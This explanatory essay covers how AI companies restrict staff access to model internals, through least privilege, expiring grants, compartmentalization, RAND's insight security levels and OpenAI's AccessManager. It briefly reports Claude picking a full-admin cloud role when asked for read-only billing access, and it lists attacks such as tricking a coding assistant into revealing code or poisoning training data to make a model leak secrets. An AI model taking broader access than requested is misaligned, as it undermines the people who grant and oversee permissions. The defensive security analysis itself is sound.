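# Restricting AI developers' access to internal tools and logs to limit what insiders can reveal

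## What developers can see inside an AI company, and five ways to limit it

Companies that develop large AI models keep most of what they know about those models private. Outsiders can send a model a question and read the answer, but they cannot see the trained model file, the methods that produced it, the instructions the company gives it before each conversation, or the record of how it arrived at a particular reply. We can call this non-public information model internals.

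Staff need access to model internals to do their work, but any of them could leak what they see, by accident or on purpose. Companies therefore limit which internals each employee or contractor can see and for how long, and they record who views them. Most of these methods come from ordinary computer security.

### Where staff come across internals

The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest internals to picture and probably the easiest to guard, because they form files that a company can keep on a few secured servers. Research know-how is messier. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, find it spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a small idea can leak in a short conversation. In daily work, staff meet the various internals in different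 places:

- Weights sit on the machines that train and run models, along with checkpoints, the copies that engineers save during training. Most staff only use them indirectly, through an internal test page.
- Architecture (the design of the network) and training code sit in code stores, including experimental branches and abandoned projects that nobody has cleaned up.
- Training methods appear in experiment trackers, which are web pages that list each training run with its settings, its data and its results. The failed runs are there too, and a rival would be glad to skip those.
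- Hidden instructions, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation, appear in configuration files and again in serving logs, the records a live system keeps of the requests it handles.
- Raw traces are full records of single model runs, with hidden instructions, tool calls, intermediate data and the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer and a prize for rivals. Engineers open them on debugging pages.
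- Internal measurements, such as the test scores of an unreleased model, turn up in dashboards, slides and chat channels.

Employees also copy this information into other places. An engineer pastes a chart into a chat, a researcher keeps a notebook on a laptop, and a draft conference talk describes a method the company never meant to publish. Internal AI assistants can then gather these scattered pieces. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that works on a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and can draw on Slack, Google Docs, Notion and the company's code. OpenAI ties the assistant to the permissions of the person asking, so employees can query only the tables they could already access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that without such a rule, a coding assistant can give people material from code repositories they aren't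 allowed to access.

### One wrong answer, one debugging page

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, gets a complaint from a shop that uses the company's model in its support chat. The model keeps telling buyers that they have 14 days to return goods, but the shop allows 30. Ruth opens a debugging feature, which shows a system's internal state so that engineers can find faults, and types in the number of one conversation.

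At the top of the page she sees the buyer's question, the model's answer, and the document that the model's search tool fetched from the shop's website. The document is last year's returns policy. That is the fault, and three items were enough to find it. But the page also contains:

- the full hidden instructions, both the company's and the shop's
- the raw chain of thought
- every tool call, with the names of internal services and an access key that somebody forgot to mask
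- the scores from the safety filters, and the threshold at which they block an answer
- the internal name of the model version, with a link to its training run in the experiment tracker
- the answer an unreleased model gave to the same question, for comparison
- a search box that opens any other customer's conversations
- a field where she can edit the hidden instructions and push the new text to the live service

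Pages like this tend to grow because teams add panels for their own kinds of fault and nobody has a reason to remove one. But the crowded page is also defensible, because Ruth could not know in advance which items she would need. If the search tool had fetched the right policy, she would have needed to look at the chain of thought next. Engineers often learn what a debugging task requires only after they have found the fault, and every rule that limits access to what the task needs has to allow for this.

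### Revealing and altering

Unlike the others, the last item on Ruth's page lets her change the model's behaviour as well as learn about it. Security specialists use "confidentiality" for protection against unwanted disclosure and "integrity" for protection against unwanted change. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that AI developers and governments have neglected integrity, including the danger that someone sabotages a model. RAND's study of research know-how deals almost entirely with confidentiality.

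Read access can be as risky as write access. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, gives a sample scheme for grading access. It rates reading sensitive data as a medium to high risk and writing it as a medium risk. For highly sensitive data, it rates both as high risk and allows nobody permanent access. O’Reilly's *Investigating Systems*, a book chapter on debugging, also warns that even read-only access invites abuse.

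Restrictions on revealing information matter most here, but they overlap with restrictions on changing the system, because a change can itself reveal something. For example, an engineer who edits a setting so that the live service prints its chain of thought both alters the system and publishes its internals.

### Three kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and people who mean no harm. Ruth's page could leak through her in three different ways.

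To show a colleague the outdated policy, she might carelessly post a screenshot of the whole page in a chat channel that the shop's staff can read.

A malicious developer who has accepted a job with a rival might spend an afternoon using the search box to find and copy chains of thought.

Or she might be honest but have typed her password into a fake sign-in page last week, and a stranger might now be using her account to open debugging pages.

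CISA classes clicking on a fraudulent email as an accident, like mistyping an email address. Security Magazine puts compromised insiders in a separate category, which seems more useful for choosing controls because the insider's mistake is brief and a hostile actor does everything that follows. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, who calls it "incredibly difficult" to tell malice, error and a stolen account apart when the credentials are genuine. A company therefore has to decide what an employee may open before it knows which of these it is dealing with.

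### Five controls

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs. The *least privilege* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary sets the limit at "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Ruth's page would then show only the question, the answer and the fetched document, for this one shop. Barrett and colleagues recommend narrow tools that each do one thing instead of open-ended ones such as a command line on a server, which lets its user do nearly anything the machine allows. The opposite is standing access, permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. Google regards permanent membership of the groups that run its live services as a risk, but Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* also acknowledges that engineers have to maintain those services, so removing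 their access altogether may not be workable.

A short-lived credential is a key or token that proves a right of access and stops working after minutes or hours. A company can use such credentials to replace standing access with time-bound access, which is permission for a stated task and period. If the three items had not explained the wrong answer, Ruth would request the chain of thought for that one conversation, cite the complaint's ticket number, and receive a token that expires after two hours. Google Cloud's guidance on temporary access recommends such an arrangement, with a record of the user's reason, but notes that limits on sensitive resources create friction for people who need those resources only occasionally.

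A review gate is a required check before a change or feature that could expose or alter internals goes live. Somebody once added a panel to Ruth's page that showed the unreleased model's answers. With a review gate, a second person would have asked who needed that panel before it went live. Multi-party approval applies the same idea to single actions, such as a request for a token, by requiring the consent of at least one further authorised person. For emergencies, companies often keep break-glass access, which skips the usual approval and leaves a record for someone to review afterwards. But for Google's most basic services, Google Cloud requires a colleague's approval even in an emergency.

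Removing raw traces means deleting the full records of model runs, stripping out the sensitive parts, or never writing them down. Google's Dapper system, which follows a single request, such as a web search, through the many machines that help answer it, is an earlier example of this approach. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that the system records which procedure one program called on another, and when. By default, it leaves out the content of the calls because it might include information that engineers investigating slowdowns have no right to see. The paper acknowledges that patterns in the content could have explained some of those slowdowns, and programmers can still choose to add data to their own traces. Leaving out content is probably a greater loss for an AI model, because names and times are often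 enough to find a slow machine, but the evidence for why an answer was wrong is in the content.

Logging of debugging use means keeping an audit log, a protected record of who used which tool or data, when, and for what stated reason. The reason is most useful when a program can check it. Barrett and colleagues describe how Google links sensitive access to a ticket or case number, so that software can test whether the record an employee opened belongs to the customer who complained. Ruth's search through other shops' conversations would fail that test. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that if she has a command line, the log may show only that she opened one, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round tools that record the commands.

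The controls do different amounts of work against each insider.

| Control | Careless | Malicious | Account taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents leaks of anything the person cannot open | Prevents browsing outside the job | Prevents the intruder from going beyond the owner's access |
| Short-lived credentials | Shortens the life of a key left in a chat or notebook | Shortens the time for copying | Shortens the use of a stolen token |
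| Review gates | Prevents a risky feature or change, if the reviewer notices | Prevents acting alone | Prevents the intruder from approving their own change |
| Removal of raw traces | Prevents leaks of the removed records | Prevents copying of the removed records | Prevents theft of the removed records |
| Logging of debugging use | Detects | Detects | Detects |

The measures are weakest in the malicious column. A researcher whose job is to improve a model's reasoning has to read chains of thought, so least privilege allows that access, and two hours is enough time to copy many files. Approval helps only if the approver exercises judgement. Google Cloud lets customers automate approvals by having software check that a valid ticket exists, which saves time, but an insider who can open a ticket can pass that check. Logging may deter a person who expects somebody to read the log, but it does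 much less to deter an intruder using Ruth's name.

Expiry only partly protects against stolen accounts. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* advise ending every session at least once a day, to reduce what a thief can do with a stolen password. This works well against someone who has copied a session token, but a thief with the password can sign in again unless the company also requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key.

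### What people already know

None of the five controls removes what a person has already learned. If Ruth reads the safety filters' blocking threshold in the morning and her token expires at noon, she will still know the number after she leaves the company. For much the same reason, CISA's definition covers people who once had access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate risk and add that many of them may not realise that what they remember is confidential.

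Least privilege and the removal of traces act before anyone sees the information, as does a review gate if it stops the panel from going up. Expiry and logging do not prevent the first look. For what someone already knows, the RAND researchers rely on non-disclosure agreements, screening when staff leave, and warnings about the consequences of sharing, all of which depend on the person's willingness to keep quiet.

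## RAND's security levels for protecting research methods

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defined five levels of security for a model's weights, each meant for a stronger class of attacker. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to "algorithmic insights", their term for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers network designs, training methods and tricks for running a finished model cheaply, but not weights, raw datasets or general knowledge that is already public.

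RAND calls the new levels insight security levels, or ISLs. A company uses them in addition to its protection for weights, and can choose different levels for methods and weights. For example, it might choose level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### Small ideas and large pipelines

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people inside the company need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. How well the insight transfers to other models and how long it stays useful affect how much a thief would gain.

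DeepMind published a good example of a small insight in 2022. With a fixed budget for training, its researchers found, developers could get a better model by making it smaller and training it on more data. Imagine that a company had discovered this rule and kept it secret. Imagine that it also owns a large training pipeline, the software that prepares the data, runs the training and recovers from crashes, in tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND's properties separate the two roughly like this:

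| Property | The one-sentence rule | The training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anyone can remember it | A thief has to copy files |
| Access | Everyone who plans a training run, and anyone who sees the settings | Many engineers, most of whom need only one part |
| Medium | Memory, slides, chat messages, the settings of every run | Mostly code stores, plus some unwritten know-how |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from a model's size and the amount of data | Outsiders see almost nothing |
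| Transferability | Works for many models | Depends on the company's own machines and tools |
| Shelf life | Lasts until a rival runs the same experiments | Shortens as hardware and models change |

Technical controls protect the pipeline much better than the rule. The company can limit who opens the code store, detect a large download and block USB drives, but none of this stops somebody from repeating the rule in conversation. One of the strongest defences for weights also depends on their size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, proposes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The cap is meant to stop a thief from getting the weights out even if the other defences fail, but any workable cap would let through a rule one sentence long.

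The pipeline is also vulnerable, because a thief who can't copy the code may find the same method in a document or hear it from a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make each security level a full set of measures for the whole workplace, rather than assigning particular controls to particular types of insight.

They also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

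### What a year of better methods is worth

Someone who steals weights can run the model immediately, whereas someone who steals a method needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. They can then use the method in every model they train, and how much they gain depends on how fast methods improve.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate based on language models from 2012 to 2023. Over that period, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then described each model with the equation

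C = k log F + b

where C is the model's capability, F is the computing power that went into training it, k is how much capability extra computing power buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a family the recipe stays the same, so differences in capability should come from computing power. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore let log F fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing the computing power by e^1.77, or roughly six.

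The yearly gain could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold, depending on which LLaMA family supplies k, and each family has only four models. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to about ninefold.

If the sixfold estimate is right, a rival with all of a company's methods from the past year could match its models with a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise need. In practice, a rival that stole the methods would gain less, because some of each year's progress is public and the rival will have made some of it independently. Faster progress probably also shortens how long any single method is worth guarding.

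### Twenty experts and 44 routes

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out how insights could leak. Ten experts came in person and ten contributed asynchronously. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and which security measures would work against them. The researchers converted the yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale, then calculated "gap scores" that compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences. They used these scores to adjust draft security levels that seemed too weak or too strong.

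A panel like this is good at finding holes in a list of defences. A specialist in recruiting spies will think of routes that a network engineer would miss. It can't show how often each kind of leak happens, or whether a company at a given level would actually withstand the attacker in question, because nobody attacked a real company to find out. The ratings have some further weaknesses:

- Only one participant came from AI research and one from AI safety. Most of the others worked in security or intelligence, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about what a restriction does to a day of research.
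- An average of yes-or-no answers measures agreement. If every expert thinks an attack is barely feasible, it gets the same top score as one they all think is easy.
- The published report has no table of the scores, so readers can't check how close the calls were.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves describe the levels as a rough tool for calibration and warn against using them as a compliance checklist.

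The resulting catalogue has 44 attack routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines (3 routes)
- stealing or misusing credentials (3)
- breaking the access control system (2)
- getting round it, for instance through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy (2)
- attacks specific to AI, such as tricking a coding assistant into revealing code (5)
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a job candidate (7)
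- surveillance and other unexpected access to data or networks (9)
- physical access to devices and buildings, up to a military takeover (9)
- attacks through suppliers (4)

Most of these come from the 2024 report on weights. The six additions are former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. All but the last rely on what a person can see, hear or remember, so they would be useless for stealing a huge weight file.

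The experts rated several routes as feasible even for the weakest attacker, a single person with a few days and $1,000. For example, the attacker could use exposed credentials, wrong settings or former employees, trick staff, or tamper with the open-source software that AI developers use. These routes succeed mainly because of mistakes and weak processes inside the company, so a company that leaves a password in a public file is still exposed even if it has expensive defences against spies.

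Workshop participants were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning spying that relies on people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment on one of the simpler methods, in which testers walked into offices at 46 companies and tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

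### Fewer people who know the whole

A company that can't stop a short idea from spreading can still limit how many people know it. Compartmentalization does this by dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights. A company might separate network designs from data processing, or current models from plans for future ones. OpenAI has kept some work secret project by project. An attacker who breaks into one compartment gets only a fraction of what the company knows, and few employees could reveal all of it.

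Compartmentalization resembles least privilege but requires more planning, because the company has to decide in advance how to divide its knowledge. Research often depends on combining knowledge from different areas.

### From ISL1 to ISL5

Each ISL includes the measures of the levels below it and corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
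| ISL2 | Professional looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| ISL3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access |
| ISL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| ISL5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

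ISL3 is the first level at which RAND expects a company to stop malicious employees. A company at ISL1 or ISL2 may still make their work harder.

Suppose the shop's wrong answer has a less obvious cause this time. The search tool fetched the current returns policy, and the chain of thought shows that the model read it but answered 14 days anyway. Ruth suspects the examples the model learned from. To check, she needs to know how another team prepared them, which is part of a secret training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a similar request from a fictional data researcher, Dr. Chen, through every security level, though they don't discuss debugging pages.

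#### ISL1

A developer would hardly notice the measures in ISL1. Accounts need a second proof of identity, and office software no longer runs macros, which are small programs that can be hidden in documents. The company uses software to monitor laptops and servers for intruders and keeps internal test models off the open internet. Non-disclosure agreements explicitly mention insights.

But any employee who signs in can read any team's code and documents. Dr. Chen opens the other team's repository and reads the complete recipe. An attacker who took over her account could do the same.

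#### ISL2

At ISL2, the company grants access by role. If a researcher can't open another team's repository, her manager asks that team's lead, who sends a summary. The arrangement relies mostly on managers' judgement.

Developers keep access keys out of any code that runs on users' machines. They need a review before they train a model on sensitive design notes, because the model might repeat the notes to outsiders. Staff may not send sensitive documents by text message or personal email. Laptops and phones have encrypted storage that the company can wipe remotely, and engineers can install only approved browser extensions. Monitoring changes little, apart from a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites.

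Ruth can still see most of her debugging page, including the hidden instructions and the chain of thought, because her role covers them. The link to the model's training run no longer opens, so she asks her manager, and perhaps a day later she gets a paragraph on how the training examples treated shop policies. If she pastes a screenshot of the whole page into the wrong chat channel, she breaks a rule, but no technical control stops her.

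#### ISL3

ISL3 adds technical enforcement of the rules. Software checks a person's role, project, location and device before opening anything sensitive. Administrator rights expire after a set time instead of being permanent.

Engineers use outside software packages only after someone has reviewed them, and they open unfamiliar code on a separate system. Build tools assemble sensitive pieces of code only when a job runs, so fewer complete copies exist. Documents carry sensitivity labels, which the file system uses to block actions such as copying to an unapproved cloud drive. Staff must lock away notebooks and printouts. Monitoring software flags departures from each person's normal behaviour. The company bans personal computers and USB drives for this work, restricts screenshots, and occasionally takes a laptop apart to check for hidden hardware.

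Compartments now have code names, lists of authorised members and their own non-disclosure agreements. Ruth can't read anything from the training team's compartment. A member of that compartment writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Her group and the training team have never exchanged anything, so the monitoring system raises an alert.

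Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the system to flag people who request material from many compartments, since a spy would do this. That alert could become a nuisance, because an engineer with a puzzling fault might do the same. If Ruth asks the training, data and safety-filter teams for help in the same week, she could look like a thief because she is being thorough.

A malicious member of the training team can reveal research methods much more easily, because that person may still know the whole training recipe. The new measures mostly make it harder to take files away or collect other teams' secrets.

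#### ISL4

The next level assumes the attacker is a state agency that may have planted an employee. Two people are needed to open the most sensitive insights, and some rooms require a fingerprint or another biometric check. The company encrypts each compartment under separate keys, so someone who fully controls one compartment's servers still can't read the others. The operating system tracks sensitive files and marks anything derived from them, which extends the export restrictions to a researcher's own notes. Developers can't use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor.

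Every copy of a critical document carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient, and working copies expire. The company may also plant "canary traps", slightly altered training recipes that reveal who leaked them. This seems risky in a research organisation, where a colleague might build on the false version. The company writes important logs to media that nobody can overwrite. Phones stay outside secure rooms, there is no Wi-Fi, and the systems that run the most sensitive work are not connected to the internet.

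Many ISL4 measures apply to employees' lives outside work. Staff must get approval for some foreign travel, disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and submit papers and some online posts for review. A security team combines building-entry records with information about travel and the content of communications. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything unusual.

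#### ISL5

At ISL5, staff may handle or discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas, and nobody works on them remotely. Each person in the most sensitive compartments belongs to only one and may need a cooling-off period before moving to another. The company buys equipment for different compartments from different suppliers. Access may depend on a national security clearance, which would exclude many researchers at companies that hire internationally. Some staff might have to live on site.

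Ruth now has to travel to a secure building to read the chain of thought. She doesn't know who works on training and couldn't discuss it with them if she did. Her request goes to administrators who may see its type but not its technical content. Two researchers write a summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long this would take. They rule out exceptions, even during outages, so the company would have to give up emergency ("break-glass") access to these insights.

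Ruth's job may not be possible at this level, because a shop's support chat has to use the internet, and from ISL4 upwards the systems that run the most sensitive methods must stay off it. A company could perhaps serve customers with models that use less sensitive methods and keep its strongest protection for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a similar case, in which a company has almost automated its own AI research and gains more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them.

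Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, named after the top level in the 2024 RAND report, describes the strictest conditions in more detail. The whole research network has no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the protected models. Nobody can write and run code interactively in an enclave, so engineers must write programs elsewhere and have them tested and signed before they run. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they must have a second authorised person present. The group doubts that a private company can vet people well enough to guard against a state, and lists government involvement as an open question.

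### Costs, disagreements and what deserves protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that ISL1 and ISL2 cost little and that many AI companies may already meet them. They compare ISL3 to normal practice among defence contractors and in other regulated industries. They advise companies that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning early, because these levels would change how a company operates, and secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up. They don't estimate the research time lost at any level, so it is difficult to tell whether a particular measure is worthwhile.

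The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, compartmentalization and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been generalising from the attacks it knew best, and the workshop had no data that could resolve the disagreement.

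They also argued about productivity, although both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security disrupted work. They disagreed mainly about whether a given company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only what protection a company would probably need to keep a particular insight from a particular attacker. They leave the company to decide whether to protect the insight, weighing its potential for harm, the chance that others will discover it anyway, and the competition. They do so because experts disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements in AI spread.

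This is a reasonable limit for a security study, but it leaves the decision with companies that have a commercial interest in secrecy. One of RAND's examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows the problem. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it made language models more useful and better at following instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out how much a thief would have gained by getting it before its publication in 2017. But publication gave the same benefit to every developer, including those who wanted to make their models safer, and a company that had applied ISL4 to the technique would have prevented that.

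The levels also provide little for employees who need restricted information for safety reasons. ISL2 includes protection for staff who report security concerns, such as a colleague who mishandles secrets. It doesn't clearly cover a researcher who believes a model is dangerous and needs another compartment's records to prove it. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, researchers who study a model's inner workings would have to work inside the weight enclaves, and they too would have to wait for approval of each new piece of code.

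## OpenAI's system for granting and ending staff access

RAND's third security level calls for administrator rights that expire automatically. OpenAI had described a system of this kind two years earlier, in its June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. The post introduces AccessManager, an internal service through which researchers and engineers request access to sensitive resources, and the access expires after a set period. The post describes the company's research computers as they were then, and OpenAI expected the arrangements to change.

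OpenAI mainly wanted to protect the weights of unreleased models, though it also mentioned "algorithmic secrets", which are roughly what RAND calls insights. At the same time, it wanted researchers to keep enough access to work productively.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that Ruth's company runs AccessManager and treats its store of raw traces as a sensitive resource. OpenAI's own example of such a resource is the storage that holds model weights. Ruth needs to see the chain of thought behind the shop's wrong answer.

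1. She signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which applies extra checks to risky sessions and looks for unusual logins, perhaps one from a country where she has never worked.
2. She searches AccessManager for the trace store and chooses a role that opens it.
3. AccessManager looks up the policy for that role. Policies can be strict or flexible, depending on the resource, and they define who may approve a request.
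4. The request goes to those approvers, who might be the people who run the trace store.
5. Because the resource is sensitive, the policy requires multi-party approval. OpenAI doesn't say how many people must agree.
6. The approvers consent, and Ruth receives access with an end time attached.
7. When the time runs out, her account drops back to its unprivileged state unless she renews the grant.
8. The system keeps a record. OpenAI names auditability as an aim but doesn't list what AccessManager writes down. Besides the usual details of an audit log, a useful entry would name the role and the approvers.

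Google has a similar system, "access on demand". Engineers are "eligible" for a powerful role but get its powers only after a colleague approves a temporary grant, which Google Cloud says typically lasts less than a day. For sensitive enough services, the engineer must also cite an ongoing emergency. OpenAI's post doesn't mention engineers having to give a reason, though AccessManager may well require one.

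Google also controls what people do once they have access. Its "safe proxies" run a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf. Harmless commands run immediately, but risky ones, such as deleting data, need a colleague's approval. Barrett and colleagues prefer this narrow kind of approval because the approver knows exactly what will happen, while someone who approves a role for two hours has to guess.

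### Roles, and a model that suggests them

Administrators give each role a set of permissions and then assign people to roles, so they don't have to decide separately about every person and every file. OpenAI applies the same method to programs on its research computers, so a training job can access only what its role allows.

The method works badly when the roles are too broad. Suppose two roles would give Ruth access to the trace store. "Support trace reader" covers nothing else, while "research engineer" also covers model checkpoints and the experiment tracker. If she has heard only of "research engineer", she will request it, and the approver will recognize the name and agree. After a few years of such approvals, most staff have access to most internal resources.

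In 2024, OpenAI connected GPT-4, then one of its leading models, to AccessManager. When a user searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would grant access to it, which OpenAI hoped would steer people towards more specific roles. A person checked the choice when someone requested the role, and again at the multi-party approval step if the policy required one.

OpenAI published no figures on how often the suggestions were right. The human check matters most when the model suggests a role that is too broad, because everything Ruth tries will work and she will have no reason to complain. If the role is too narrow, she gets an error message and asks again.

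Newer models can still make this mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked the company's model Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

Models can also look for excess permissions people already hold. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that the company uses its models to find "overly privileged identities" before attackers do. This may be more useful than better suggestions, which don't affect the broad roles staff have accumulated.

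### How much exposure expiry removes

Suppose that 400 engineers hold standing access to raw logs, and each of them needs the logs for four hours a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so the logs are exposed for

400 × 168 = 67,200 person-hours.

If each engineer had access only while using the logs, the figure would be

400 × 4 = 1,600 person-hours.

This is a fall of almost 98%. On average, about ten accounts could open the logs at any given time, instead of 400. A thief who took over one engineer's account at a random time would have a 1 in 42 chance of being able to open them.

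The calculation assumes that every grant starts when the engineer sits down to work and ends when the work does. Real grants have to be longer, because nobody knows in advance how long a fault will take to find. More generally,

exposure = engineers × grants per engineer × hours per grant.

If each engineer's four hours consist of one hour on each of four days, the company has these options:

| Arrangement | Requests a week | Exposure in person-hours |
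|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 0 | 67,200 |
| One week-long grant each | 400 | 67,200 |
| Four 24-hour grants each | 1,600 | 38,400 |
| Four 8-hour grants each | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| Four 1-hour grants each | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If everyone renews their week-long grants, staff have the same access as they would with standing access, but with more paperwork. Day-long grants remove only 43% of the exposure, and most of the benefit comes from limiting grants to a working day or less.

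Handling 1,600 requests a week at three minutes each would also take 80 hours, which is full-time work for two people, or for four if every request needs two approvers. If engineers wait 15 minutes for each answer, they wait a total of 400 hours a week, or one hour per engineer for every four spent with the logs. Many would do something else meanwhile, but an engineer tracing a fault may lose track of their reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published how long AccessManager requests take.

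Person-hours also don't measure how much each grant gives access to. An hour of access to the entire log store is probably more dangerous than a day of access to the trace of a single conversation.

### What happens inside an approved window

Expiry doesn't prevent engineers from misusing access during the approved hours. Even a careful approver would be right to grant a malicious engineer's request if it was based on a real ticket.

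OpenAI relied on other defences here. In 2024 its research network blocked outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, which would have made copied files difficult to send out directly. OpenAI also had tools for detecting misuse but withheld the details, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging them. Neither defence would stop the engineer from photographing a screen.

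The other weakness, Barrett and colleagues warn, is that an engineer asked to approve a request may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or somebody standing over their desk. They think multi-party approval is of little value if people can't say no, so they suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

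Approvers can also stop reading the requests they approve. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, which in its manual mode asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate is weak evidence by itself because most of the commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

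Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

These numbers may not carry over to staff access. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also judging an agent's commands, whereas a colleague's request comes with a name, and the approver may know the project. But if approvers of staff access were equally inattentive, a second one wouldn't help much. Two people who each catch 13.6% of bad requests, independently of each other, would together catch

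1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because the second person may assume that the first one checked.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. People seem to look harder at requests that are larger, rarer and easier to understand. This is awkward for a company that wants short access windows, which produce many small requests. If ten approvers shared the 1,600 weekly requests in the example, each would get 32 every working day.

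People who tire of prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Staff who can renew a grant with one click, or ask for a role that lasts longer, may similarly use those options to avoid repeated access requests.

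### What OpenAI set out to build in 2026

A company can reduce the number of access requests by granting harmless access automatically. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a job description online in June 2026, tasks the new manager with replacing "broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access". Routine access would become automatic. Sensitive access would depend on context and end after a set time, and the system would record who was responsible for it.

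Ruth's company might use three tiers of access. She could open the question, the answer and the fetched document at any time. If she wanted to read the chain of thought from one conversation, software would check that her ticket was open and belonged to that shop, then give her two hours of access. If she wanted to download traces in bulk, two people would have to read her reasons and agree. Human approvers would then see perhaps a few dozen requests a week and have time to think about them.

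The tiers depend on the company knowing what resources it has and who can reach them, so the job description includes a catalogue of resources and an "access graph", a map of how permissions connect. For example, Ruth may belong to an on-call group inside a larger engineering group that has permission to read a storage account full of checkpoints. She can then read the checkpoints even though nobody decided to give her that access, and a list of permissions granted to her by name wouldn't show it.

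A job description doesn't establish what a company already has, but the word "replace" suggests that some broad standing privilege remained after two years of AccessManager, at least in parts of the company. In October 2026 OpenAI was still advertising for people to build the underlying systems. Its listing *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* includes access governance, auditability and policy enforcement among the things the engineer would design and improve.

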